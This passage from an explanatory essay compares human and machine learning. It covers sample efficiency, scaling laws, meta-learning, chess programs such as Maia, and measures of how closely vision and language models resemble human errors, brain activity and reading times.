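The brain has far more connections than any current model has weights, and larger models learn more from the same data. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, to argue that this can't close the gap. It predicts a model's loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. In a model that makes the best use of its computation, the size term *A*/*N*^*α* equals *β*/*α* times the data term. With *α* at about 0.34 and *β* at about 0.28, that is 0.82 times. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so it could have a data term 1.82 times as large and still reach the same loss. It would need less data by a factor of

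1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

which Patel rounds to 10. Compared with a gap of 50,000, this is very little. However, the formula extends a trend far beyond the models that DeepMind measured. It also concerns the prediction of text, and people are probably worse at that than language models are, so equal loss doesn't mean equal skill.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts more weight on imagined practice. A system can learn a model of its surroundings, predict the results of different actions, and learn from those predictions as well as from real events. EfficientZero V2 does this for Atari games. After 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours, its median score across the games was 1.29 times the human standard. It still struggled with games that need long exploration before any reward.

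This is impressive sample efficiency from very narrow data, but EfficientZero V2 has to practise each game to learn it, so it is not evidence of general ability. Byrnes also objects to ignoring imagined practice when measuring sample efficiency. He says AlphaZero might have needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could have imagined the other 40 million, but those 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learned. A person imagining a game is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so imagination takes time that could have gone to new experience.

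### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations lead to different predictions. If richer input matters most, a network trained on recordings of everything one child sees and hears should learn language from far fewer words than the same network trained on transcripts alone. If evolved expectations matter most, the recordings should help much less, and people should lose most of their advantage on tasks where those expectations are useless. If people have a better general method of learning, they should stay ahead even on those tasks, and in new fields such as programming.

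The altered platform game tested people without some of their usual expectations, but the players still understood space, movement and cause and effect. Researchers can also run the opposite test by giving machines more prior knowledge. A comment below the essay cites a 2021 system with hand-built concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, which learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. This is evidence that priors matter in such games, though it doesn't show where people get theirs.

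Byrnes proposes an even fairer comparison, in which a learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing program would then drive like a person, and that a company would have built one that did if it could, because that would be much easier than what self-driving car developers do now. The essay's author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person. That would be much less data than current systems need, but much more driving than the 30 hours in Byrnes's comparison.

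### Practice on invented languages

Some researchers have tried to produce a human-like ability directly, using training data that contain no human text. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this with systematic generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, which Hill and colleagues had tested in their agents.

Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* describes a test by Lake and Baroni in which nonsense words stood for coloured dots or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red dot, and "fep" might triple whatever came before it, so that "dax fep" meant three red dots. The network saw a few phrases with their dots and then had to produce the dots for new phrases. Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer, starting from random weights, on many small languages of this kind. Because the rules changed from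 one language to the next, the network had to learn to work them out from the examples.

At its best, the network answered every question correctly, while 25 people averaged about 81% and GPT-4 scored 58%. GPT-4's training data was far broader, so breadth was neither necessary nor sufficient for this skill. When Lake and Baroni also trained the network on people's answers, it made the same kinds of mistakes they did. For example, people often answered as if each word stood for exactly one dot, and the network did so equally often.

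The ability was narrow, however. The network failed on longer sequences and on words it had not seen in practice. Lake described the method as simply giving the network practice, and that practice was on the same type of problem as the test. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes networks trained on many related tasks as sample-efficient within one domain, whereas ordinary training works in any domain but needs much more data. Such a network can learn a new language from a few examples after training on a great many that taught it how such languages work, so its training also had to be varied, but only in the relevant rules.

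### Small networks for the ARC puzzles

Several systems from 2025 solved ARC's grid puzzles without pretraining on text or photographs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has tens of millions of weights, compared with many billions in a large language model. It works on a puzzle by repeatedly running two linked modules, one of which updates more slowly. The Tiny Recursive Model did better with a single, smaller network that repeatedly revises its answer. Both trained on ARC puzzles and many recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of them.

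The ARC Prize Foundation tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model accounted for its score. Replacing the model's two-module hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score only slightly. Repeatedly revising the answer contributed much more. Most of the model's skill came from training on the worked examples supplied with the test puzzles, and training on other puzzles added relatively little. The model had therefore learned to solve those particular puzzles more than puzzles in general.

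CompressARC trains a new network from random weights on each puzzle, with no other data. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the worked examples, then uses it to produce the missing answer. It solved only a minority of the puzzles, but those solutions show that a network can infer an unfamiliar rule from about three examples without previous training.

Its designers made up for some of the missing data by building the network to treat different colours and directions, for example, alike until the puzzle requires a distinction. This works much like the head start that evolution may have given people. But a structure made for coloured grids won't help with a contract or a recipe, and none of the three systems can do anything outside the kind of puzzle its designers prepared it for.

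### Abstract patterns before text

Another possibility is to teach a network general habits with artificial data before it sees any language. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied duplicated web text). They generated sequences from cellular automata, grids whose cells change at each step according to the cells around them. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a transformer could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. They left out sequences that were trivially regular or close to random noise.

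After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the transformer was trained as usual on web text, mathematics or code. It reached the same level 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network started from random weights, and its perplexity was up to 6% lower. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit vanished when the researchers reset the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The network had apparently learned to find rules in the preceding tokens and apply them, which is useful for almost any kind of text.

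This is some of the best evidence that data can have general value without covering the subjects a model will later face. The patterns contain no facts or words, yet they helped with language more than a larger quantity of language did. They are varied in that every sequence has its own rule, which fits the earlier finding that a network learns a general method when it is trained on too many tasks to memorise. However, the network still needed broad, ordinary text to learn words and facts, and learning 1.5 times as fast closes almost none of a 50,000-fold gap.

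Developers can also get more from text they already have. The essay describes a 2025 method that finds pairs of related documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the documents this model writes to the training data. In models with 3 and 6 billion weights, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much distinct text. The method takes extra computation. Because the original collection was already broad, the method reduces the need for quantity more than the need for breadth.

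### Self-play in language models

Self-play made AlphaZero superhuman at chess but no better at anything else. Two projects from 2025 used self-play to improve a language model's reasoning beyond the tasks it practised. SPIRAL uses reinforcement learning to train a model to win simple text-based games against itself, such as noughts and crosses and a small version of poker. The model also got better at mathematics problems, although it had not practised any. In Absolute Zero, a model invents short programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Its scores rose in both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people.

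The results suggest that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks can improve reasoning in other fields. But they are weak evidence that broad data are unnecessary, because both projects began with language models already pretrained on a huge range of human text, including mathematics and code. The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the data for the later reinforcement learning stage. That stage may have taught the models new reasoning, or it may have made them more consistent in using what they had learned from text.

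Running the same self-play on models with narrower pretraining would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary web text and another on an equal amount of text with all the mathematics and code removed, then train both on the same games and briefly on mathematics. If the games helped both models equally, the benefit would not depend on pretraining on mathematics.

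## What it means for a system to be human-like

The claim that human data make a system human-like can mean at least five things. The system might give the answers people give, make the errors people make, represent things internally as people do, learn things in a similar order, or have similar motives. Real systems often have one of these similarities without another.

A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful person doing sums, but it never forgets to carry a digit. A program can also make the same errors as people without the ignorance that usually explains them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a chess program imitating beginners made serious blunders even though its internal activity encoded the threats it had failed to answer.

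Similar representations don't guarantee similar errors. CORnet-S, a brain-inspired vision network, did better than any earlier network on Brain-Score, a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well a network's activity predicts the firing of neurons. But *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that CORnet-S's mistakes on altered photographs coincided with people's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

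AlphaZero learned some things about chess in the order people do, without training on any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tracked how its evaluation of positions changed during training. At first it depended mainly on material (the pieces each side has left), as beginners' judgments do. King safety and mobility became important later. But AlphaZero did not end up playing like a person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that its games have features that human games lack.

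The order wasn't always human either. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and gradually narrowed its choice. In the earliest recorded human games, White nearly always advanced the king's pawn, and play became more varied over the following centuries. If the entropy of these choices is turned into an effective number of first moves, AlphaZero went from 20 to about 7 or 8, while people went from 1.3 to 3.7. (This compares one program's training with the history of a whole community, which is not how any one person learns.)

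The chess engine Stockfish resembles a tournament player in its motive, since it chooses moves in order to win, but it often picks moves that people wouldn't. Maia, which learned from human games, tends to play the moves people play, but it was trained to predict those moves rather than to win. Even Stockfish's goal is only a small part of what a person may want from a game, which can include entertaining a friend or finishing before dinner.

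### Error consistency

If a person and a network each recognise 80 pictures out of 100, they may have failed on the same 20 or on entirely different ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore check whether each was right or wrong on every single picture, and correct the result for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A *κ* of 1 means the two succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. Zero means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a negative value means one tends to succeed where the other fails.

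Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and a model 90%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, then

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

Most of the 80% agreement arises because both are good at the task. On one set of altered photographs, people scored about 0.33 when compared with one another, and CORnet-S scored 0.07 when compared with people.

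*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret *κ*. Two equally accurate observers would be expected to have a *κ* of 0.25 if the second copied the first on a quarter of the pictures and responded independently on the rest.

*κ* is harder to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy, because it cannot reach 1. In the example above, even if the person had also failed on every picture the model got wrong, the two would agree on only 90% of the pictures and *κ* would be 0.62. If the model made no errors, *κ* would be 0, whichever pictures the person got wrong. A model can therefore look less human-like merely because it is better at the task.

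The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 pictures the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend using at least 1,000. When they re-examined the Brain-Score ranking for error consistency, the best model stood out, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

*κ* is calculated only from whether each answer was right, so different wrong answers are treated the same. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the model mistakes it for a lorry, this counts as agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

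### Comparing representations

It is hard to compare a network's internal activity with a brain's directly, because nobody knows which unit in the network, if any, corresponds to which brain cell. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing relationships between inputs. Researchers show a person and a network the same pictures and record the pattern of activity each picture produces. For every pair of pictures, they calculate how different the two patterns are, often as 1 minus their correlation. They do this separately for the brain and the network, then check whether the pairs come in the same order. Here is an invented example:

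| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | Difference in network A | Difference in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog and cat** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Dog and car** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Cat and car** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Network A's differences are smaller than the brain's but come in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Network B's come in the opposite order, so its correlation is −1. A real study uses many more pictures, and 100 pictures give 4,950 pairs.

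The result depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If every animal in the set stands on grass and every car is on a road, a network that responds only to backgrounds could match the brain quite well. The analysis also can't show whether the network uses these differences when it produces an answer.

Another approach is to predict the brain's responses from the network. Researchers record how one small region of the brain responds to many pictures or sentences, give the network the same ones, and fit a formula such as

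predicted response = *b* + Σ *wⱼ* *aⱼ*

where *aⱼ* is the activity of unit *j* in the network. They choose *b* and the weights *wⱼ* using some of the inputs, then test the formula on the others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. Brain recordings vary even when a person sees the same picture twice, so researchers often divide the score by the highest correlation that this noise allows. A correlation of 0.3 with a limit of 0.5 would become 60%.

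This test is lenient because the fitting can pick out a few hundred useful units and ignore thousands that resemble nothing in the brain. A high score shows that the network contains information that varies with the brain's response, but not that the brain computes this information in the same way or that the two would make the same decisions, as CORnet-S illustrates.

A probe is a formula fitted to predict a concept, such as whether the opponent can capture a queen, from a network's activity. McGrath and colleagues used probes to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. This suggests that a system doesn't need human data to develop some of the same concepts as people, at least when it has to solve the same problem. But McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, and that its success doesn't prove the network uses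 the concept to choose a move.

### Surprisal and reading time

For language, researchers can compare each word's surprisal, a measure of how hard it is for a model to predict, with how long people take to read the word. Surprisal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the word, and it is the error that pretraining reduces. Researchers measure reading time by tracking people's eyes or having them press a key to reveal each new word.

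Long and rare words take longer to read in any case, so researchers include these factors in the formula:

reading time = *a* + *b* · surprisal + *c* · length + *d* · rarity

They then check how much worse the formula fits without surprisal. Suppose *b* is 10 milliseconds per unit of surprisal. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61, and a word with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. If the two words are equally long and equally rare, the first should take about 23 milliseconds longer to read.

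A good fit between a model's surprisals and human reading times means that people tend to slow down at words to which the model assigns a low probability. It doesn't show that the model and people understand the sentence in the same way, since even a simple table of how often one word follows another can supply surprisals. A model may also predict too well to resemble a reader. One that has memorised the names of minor politicians will give a low surprisal to a name that makes most people pause.

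### Maia

Chess is an unusually clean test of whether training on human data makes a system behave like a human. Ratings measure each player's skill, and websites hold records of vast numbers of games. Programs have also long been better than people at chess, so a lack of ability can't explain why a program fails to play like a person.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia with the same kind of network as AlphaZero but trained it on human games from the chess website Lichess. They made nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900 (the Lichess average was 1525), and trained each on 12 million games. The network learned to predict the move the person made, and Maia plays the move with the highest predicted probability. It doesn't search ahead, because even a small amount of search made its predictions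 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

The researchers tested Maia on about 500,000 positions from new games in each rating band. They left out the first few moves, which players often memorise, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left. Stockfish chose the same move as the person 33–41% of the time, depending on its settings and the players' ratings. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reached 46% at most. Each version of Maia scored between 50.8% and 52.9% on the band it predicted best. This was usually the band just above the one it had learned from. The lowest score of any version on any band from 1100 to 1900 was 46%, the same as Leela's highest.

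Making a chess engine weaker did not make it play more like a weak person. Chess websites give ordinary players a chance by limiting how far ahead Stockfish can look. When limits like these were tested, the strongest settings were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. One of several versions of Leela from earlier in its training matched people's moves 40% of the time whether their rating was 1100, 1500 or 1900. People evidently make particular kinds of mistakes, and a program doesn't acquire them just by becoming worse at chess. Maia was better than Leela at predicting human moves of almost every quality, including blunders.

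Maia and Leela differ in objective as well as data, since Leela learned to win and Maia learned to predict. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Chessformer*. They trained networks of one new design to predict the recorded moves and results of either human games or games that Leela had played against itself. The human games produced Maia-3, the latest version of Maia. Leela's games produced a network that made Leela stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Networks that learn by imitation can therefore turn out very differently depending on whom or what they imitate. The comparison isn't perfect, because the engine's network was more than twice as large, and Monroe and colleagues don't report how often it chose human moves.

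### Maia's successors

Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the nine separate models with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. It also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Monroe and colleagues compared these programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

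| Program | Number of weights | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Maia** | 92 million | 51.6% |
| **Maia-2** | 23 million | 52.0% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| **Allie, with search** | 355 million | 55.9% |
| **Maia-3** | 79 million | 57.1% |

Search helped Allie predict the moves of players rated 2300 and above, perhaps because experts calculate further ahead than most people. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. It also mentions a version of KataGo that predicts how people of a given strength played Go in a given era.

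GPT-3.5 is a general language model, yet it predicted human chess moves better than two programs built for the purpose. It had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of each game, which Maia-2 did not. But broad training data was unnecessary, because Maia-3 was trained only on chess games and predicted human moves even better, with less than a two-thousandth as many weights. None of the Maia programs can play draughts, explain a move or answer an email. Training on narrow human data can therefore make a system behave like people in one activity without making it general.

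Maia-3 matches the player's move 57% of the time, but its other moves may also be human-like, because people with the same rating often choose different moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing this variability. Suppose 60% of players would choose one move in a position and 40% another. A program that always predicts the first will be right 60% of the time. One that varies its choice exactly as people do will be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, although it imitates the group better.

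Researchers can reduce this problem by modelling one person at a time. They first did this by retraining Maia on a single player's games, which improved its accuracy on that player by 4 to 5 points but took at least 5,000 games. A later system, Maia4All, first learns from a set of example players with about 2,500 games each. It then models a new player by finding which example players they resemble, so it needs far fewer of the new player's games.

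### Beginners' blunders in Maia-2

The chess program Maia-2 can be used to test whether a program that errs like a beginner also lacks the knowledge a beginner lacks. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They used probes to look for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in its internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, with little difference between the lowest and highest rating settings.

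Next they retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the retraining used only the activity that Maia-2 produces at its highest rating. The network already had the information needed for a good move at the low setting, but that setting changed how it used the information.

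This is probably a result of training one network to imitate everybody. Maia-2 had to encode threats to predict strong players' moves, and it could then learn when weaker players would miss them. A network trained only on beginners' games might encode less. The probes covered only facts about the current position, not plans several moves long, and nobody ran an equivalent test on human beginners, who sometimes overlook threats they understand perfectly well. Still, Jiao and colleagues conclude that imitating a beginner's behaviour is not enough to show what a beginner knows. A teacher who used such a program to identify what a pupil didn't understand could be misled, even if it predicted every move the pupil made.

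## What makes vision and language models resemble people

In chess, learning from human games instead of self-play makes a program's moves much more human. This comparison is harder to make for vision and language models, because nearly all of them learn from pictures people took or text people wrote. Researchers have instead compared models that differ in the amount and type of training data, the architecture or the training objective. Data usually matters more than architecture, but the effect of more data depends on which kind of human likeness the researchers measured.

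### Errors on distorted pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 vision models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or rotated photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The models' training sets ranged from 1 million to almost 1 billion images.

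The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they still failed on different pictures. These are some of the average values of *κ*, the measure of error consistency (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement):

| Model | Training images | *κ* with people |
|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | 400 million | 0.281 |
| **BiT-M (ResNet-101)** | 14 million | 0.252 |
| **SWSL (ResNeXt-101)** | 940 million | 0.237 |
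| **ResNet-50** | About 1 million | 0.208 |
| **Noisy Student** | 300 million | 0.169 |
| **AlexNet** | About 1 million | 0.165 |

Geirhos and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of data, architecture and objective across all 52 models. Training on more images than ImageNet contains made errors significantly more human-like. Transformers also made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, though the evidence was weaker. The objective had no significant effect by itself, but it influenced how much a larger dataset helped. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in *κ*.

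The number of images can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Student trained on 300 times as many images as ResNet-50 and was far more accurate, yet its errors were less like people's. CLIP trained on about as many images as Noisy Student, and its errors were the most like people's. To test whether better labels explained this, the researchers used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not help. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did very badly, so CLIP's objective isn't enough on its own either. The variety of CLIP's images, which probably explains much of its robustness, may also have made its errors more human, but the researchers did not vary it separately.

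The content of the training images strongly affects which errors a network makes. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are different convolutional networks, but after training on the same photographs they had a *κ* of 0.74 with each other on sketches and 0.68 on pictures reduced to edges. When the researchers compared ResNet-50 with a second ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, *κ* was only 0.44 on sketches and 0.10 on edges, though the difference almost disappeared on silhouettes. They suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as using the background to identify an animal.

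More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets, such as sketches and silhouettes, where people were still more accurate. On the other twelve, many models had overtaken people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human. This is partly arithmetic, because *κ* can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. But we would also expect it if the models were learning to recognise objects rather than to imitate people. A model that is worse than people at a task will often become more like them as it improves, but once it has overtaken them, there is no particular reason for it to keep their remaining errors.

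### Judgements of similarity

A network could make human-like errors and still differ greatly from people in which objects it represents as similar. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested this with 1.46 million human judgements of pictures from 1,854 categories. For each judgement, a person chose the odd one out of three pictures.

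A network can do the same task without any extra training. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, *x*, and the similarity of two pictures is

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

This score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a cat and a dog score 0.8, a cat and a candelabra 0.2, and a dog and a candelabra 0.1, the cat and dog are the closest pair and the candelabra is the network's odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. People often disagree about less obvious cases, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of choices.

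Across the models, ImageNet accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how closely a network's judgements agreed with people's. Among models trained on ImageNet, larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did, and architecture made little difference when the training objective was the same. Agreement varied substantially, however, among networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained with different objectives.

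The training objective therefore clearly affected similarity judgements, although it had no significant effect on errors by itself in the work by Geirhos and colleagues. This is plausible, because a network that learns to label pictures has to distinguish dogs from cats, but it does not have to place dogs closer to cats than to lorries. Two objectives could produce equally accurate labels but quite different distances between categories.

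Broader data helped too. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on captioned web images, or on collections larger and more diverse than ImageNet, were generally closer to people, especially after a simple adjustment to the similarities computed from the networks. After it, the best models matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices. But models trained on captioned images did about equally well whether they had 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so more images of the same sort would probably not close the remaining gap.

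Choosing training images for their relevance to people doesn't guarantee that a network will perceive more as people do. The EcoSet collection, which covers object categories that matter in people's lives, was built partly for that purpose. Yet networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people's similarity judgements less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

### Likeness to the brain

Most comparisons between networks and brains use models that others have already trained, and these usually differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training eight versions of DINOv3, a transformer from Meta that learns from images without labels. Five versions differed in size and learned from 1.7 billion ordinary photographs. The other three had 300 million weights each, and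 each learned from 10 million images of one kind: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

The researchers used each network's activity to predict brain activity in people looking at the same photographs. They used brain scans of eight people, which show where activity occurs, and magnetic recordings of four, which show when it occurs. In the largest network, training raised the average correlation with the brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation was 0.45 in the part of the brain that the network predicted best. In a separate comparison, increasing a network's size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. Most of that gain was in regions that do more abstract processing, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex.

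Training on satellite or cell images also made the network more brain-like, but ordinary photographs worked better, even for the first visual area of the cortex. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs resemble what brains have had to process. However, the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, so the difference could arise because these were unfamiliar to the networks trained on other images. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help distinguish these explanations. The photographs also cover many more kinds of scene than the cell images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of their breadth from that of their relevance to people.

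The network came to resemble the first visual areas early in training and the prefrontal cortex much later. The farther a region was from the first visual area, the more training the network needed to reach half its final similarity score for that region (correlation 0.91). The regions that grow most between infancy and adulthood also tended to be the last ones the network came to resemble. This is some evidence that networks and people learn in a similar order, but all the recordings came from adults, so it doesn't show that children's brains go through the same stages.

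Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions. Earlier researchers, including Conwell and colleagues in 2024, had often relied on ready-made models whose training differed. Gokce and Schrimpf compared each model with recordings from four visual areas of primate brains, and with the pattern of mistakes that primates make when they confuse one object with another. A score of 1 is the highest possible. As the amount of computation used in training, *C*, increased, the scores followed these curves:

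behaviour = 1 − 1.4 · *C*^(−0.06)

brain activity = 0.48 − 0.55 · *C*^(−0.16)

where *C* is in units of 10¹³ arithmetical operations. The behaviour curve approaches a perfect score, but very slowly. Ten times as much computation removes about 13% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The curve for brain activity can't get past 0.48, however much computation a developer uses. Both curves are extrapolations from fairly small models, so the claim that behaviour will eventually match perfectly is much less secure than the finding that the two scores diverge.

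Gokce and Schrimpf also varied data and network size separately and found that extra data helped more. A developer with ten times as much computation would do best to use about five times as much data and a network twice as large. Convolutional networks resembled the brain quite well before any training, presumably because their architecture suits images. They did much better than transformers when there was little data, but with enough data the architectures reached similar scores. Changing the training objective affected how quickly a network became brain-like but hardly changed how brain-like it ended up.

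The results also offer some evidence about breadth. The scores of models trained on parts of ImageNet and EcoSet accurately predicted the result for ImageNet-21k, a larger general collection. Models trained on Places365, which contains only pictures of places, scored lower than predicted. Training on handwritten digits had almost no effect on likeness to the brain, even with a very large supply of images. A narrow collection therefore seems to limit this kind of likeness. But places and digits also differ from the objects in the test, so the results don't show whether an equally narrow collection closer to the test would have worked.

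### When better models become less human-like

Vision models may even become less like the brain as they improve. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of ready-made vision models with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate models predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best of them explained about half of the variation. Beyond that point, more accurate models predicted them less well. EVA-02, a 2023 model that recognised objects more accurately than people, was no better at predicting the responses than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Linsley's team had first reported the problem in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023).

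The models had apparently learned to use different evidence from people. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a picture that showed what the object was. Linsley and colleagues compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The best-matching model captured about half of the variation in people's choices, and more accurate models matched much less well. These models often used backgrounds, textures or watermarks. A watermark can be a good clue if many pictures of one kind of animal come from the same photo agency, but a person wouldn't normally use it to recognise the animal.

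Among less accurate models, those trained on more data predicted the neurons better, but among more accurate ones, no feature of the design or training, including the diversity of the training data, explained the differences in prediction. So breadth may help a network reach roughly human ability, but these results give no reason to expect that more breadth will keep making it more like a primate.

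Likeness may not fall, because Gokce and Schrimpf found only that it levels off. They trained all their models in similar ways, whereas the other comparison used ready-made models from many developers that differed in many respects. The downward trend also describes only the best-matching models at each level of accuracy. Both teams agree, however, that better object recognition no longer makes networks more like the visual brain.

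A similar reversal occurs in language. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) set out to explain why the surprisals of larger models predict people's reading times less accurately. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model. Larger models usually also learn from more text, so either size or data could be the cause. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied the two separately. Most models of the sizes then in use fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and the fit worsened with further training. Oh concluded that the amount of data was mainly responsible, although a model also needs a certain minimum size to develop human-like expectations.

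Word frequency is a likely explanation. Suppose a name occurs once in every 100 million words. Someone who had heard or read 210 million words by the age of 18 would have come across it about twice. It would appear about 20 times in a model's training data if the data contained two billion words, and 100,000 times if it contained ten trillion. A model can learn from that many examples exactly when the name is likely to appear, but the person still finds it surprising.

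Suppose reading slows by 10 milliseconds for each unit of surprisal. If further training raises the probability a model assigns to the name from 0.001 to 0.1, its surprisal falls from 6.91 to 2.30. The predicted delay becomes 46 milliseconds shorter, although the reader has not changed. If this explanation is right, extra training should harm the fit mostly on rare words, because common words appear often in both people's reading and models' training data.

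The best model, trained on two billion tokens, has still seen roughly ten times as many words as an 18-year-old would have by the higher estimate. A network may need more text than a person to learn ordinary grammar and common expressions, and by then it has seen more rare words than most people have. If so, no single amount of text would make it match people on both common language and rare words.

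The effect of more data therefore varies with the measure and with how much data a model already has:

| Kind of likeness | Where more data increase it | Where the gain stops or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **Failing on the same distorted pictures** | On five sets where people were more accurate | On twelve sets, more accurate models were no more human-like |
| **Choosing the same odd one out** | Larger and more diverse collections than ImageNet | No clear gain from 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images |
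| **Confusing the same objects** | Throughout the range tested | None found |
| **Predicting activity in the visual brain** | Small and medium-sized collections | Levels off, and may fall in the most accurate models |
| **Predicting reading times** | Up to about two billion tokens | Falls with further training |

These results are mostly about the quantity of data, because few of the experiments changed only its breadth. They suggest that a model becomes more human-like as it gains knowledge and skills that people have, but can become less human-like when it gains knowledge that people lack. The main exception is the pattern of mistakes in telling objects apart, which kept becoming more human-like as models grew. A model could still give the same answer as a person while using different parts of the picture.

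### Training on human judgements and choices

If ordinary objectives stop making a model more human-like, developers can change the objective. The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and alters only how its outputs are compared. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied the list of numbers the network produced for each picture by a matrix that gave more weight to some features and less to others. They chose the matrix using human odd-one-out judgements on some pictures and tested it on others. It brought the computed similarities between pictures considerably closer to human judgements, and it also helped on two other sets of judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

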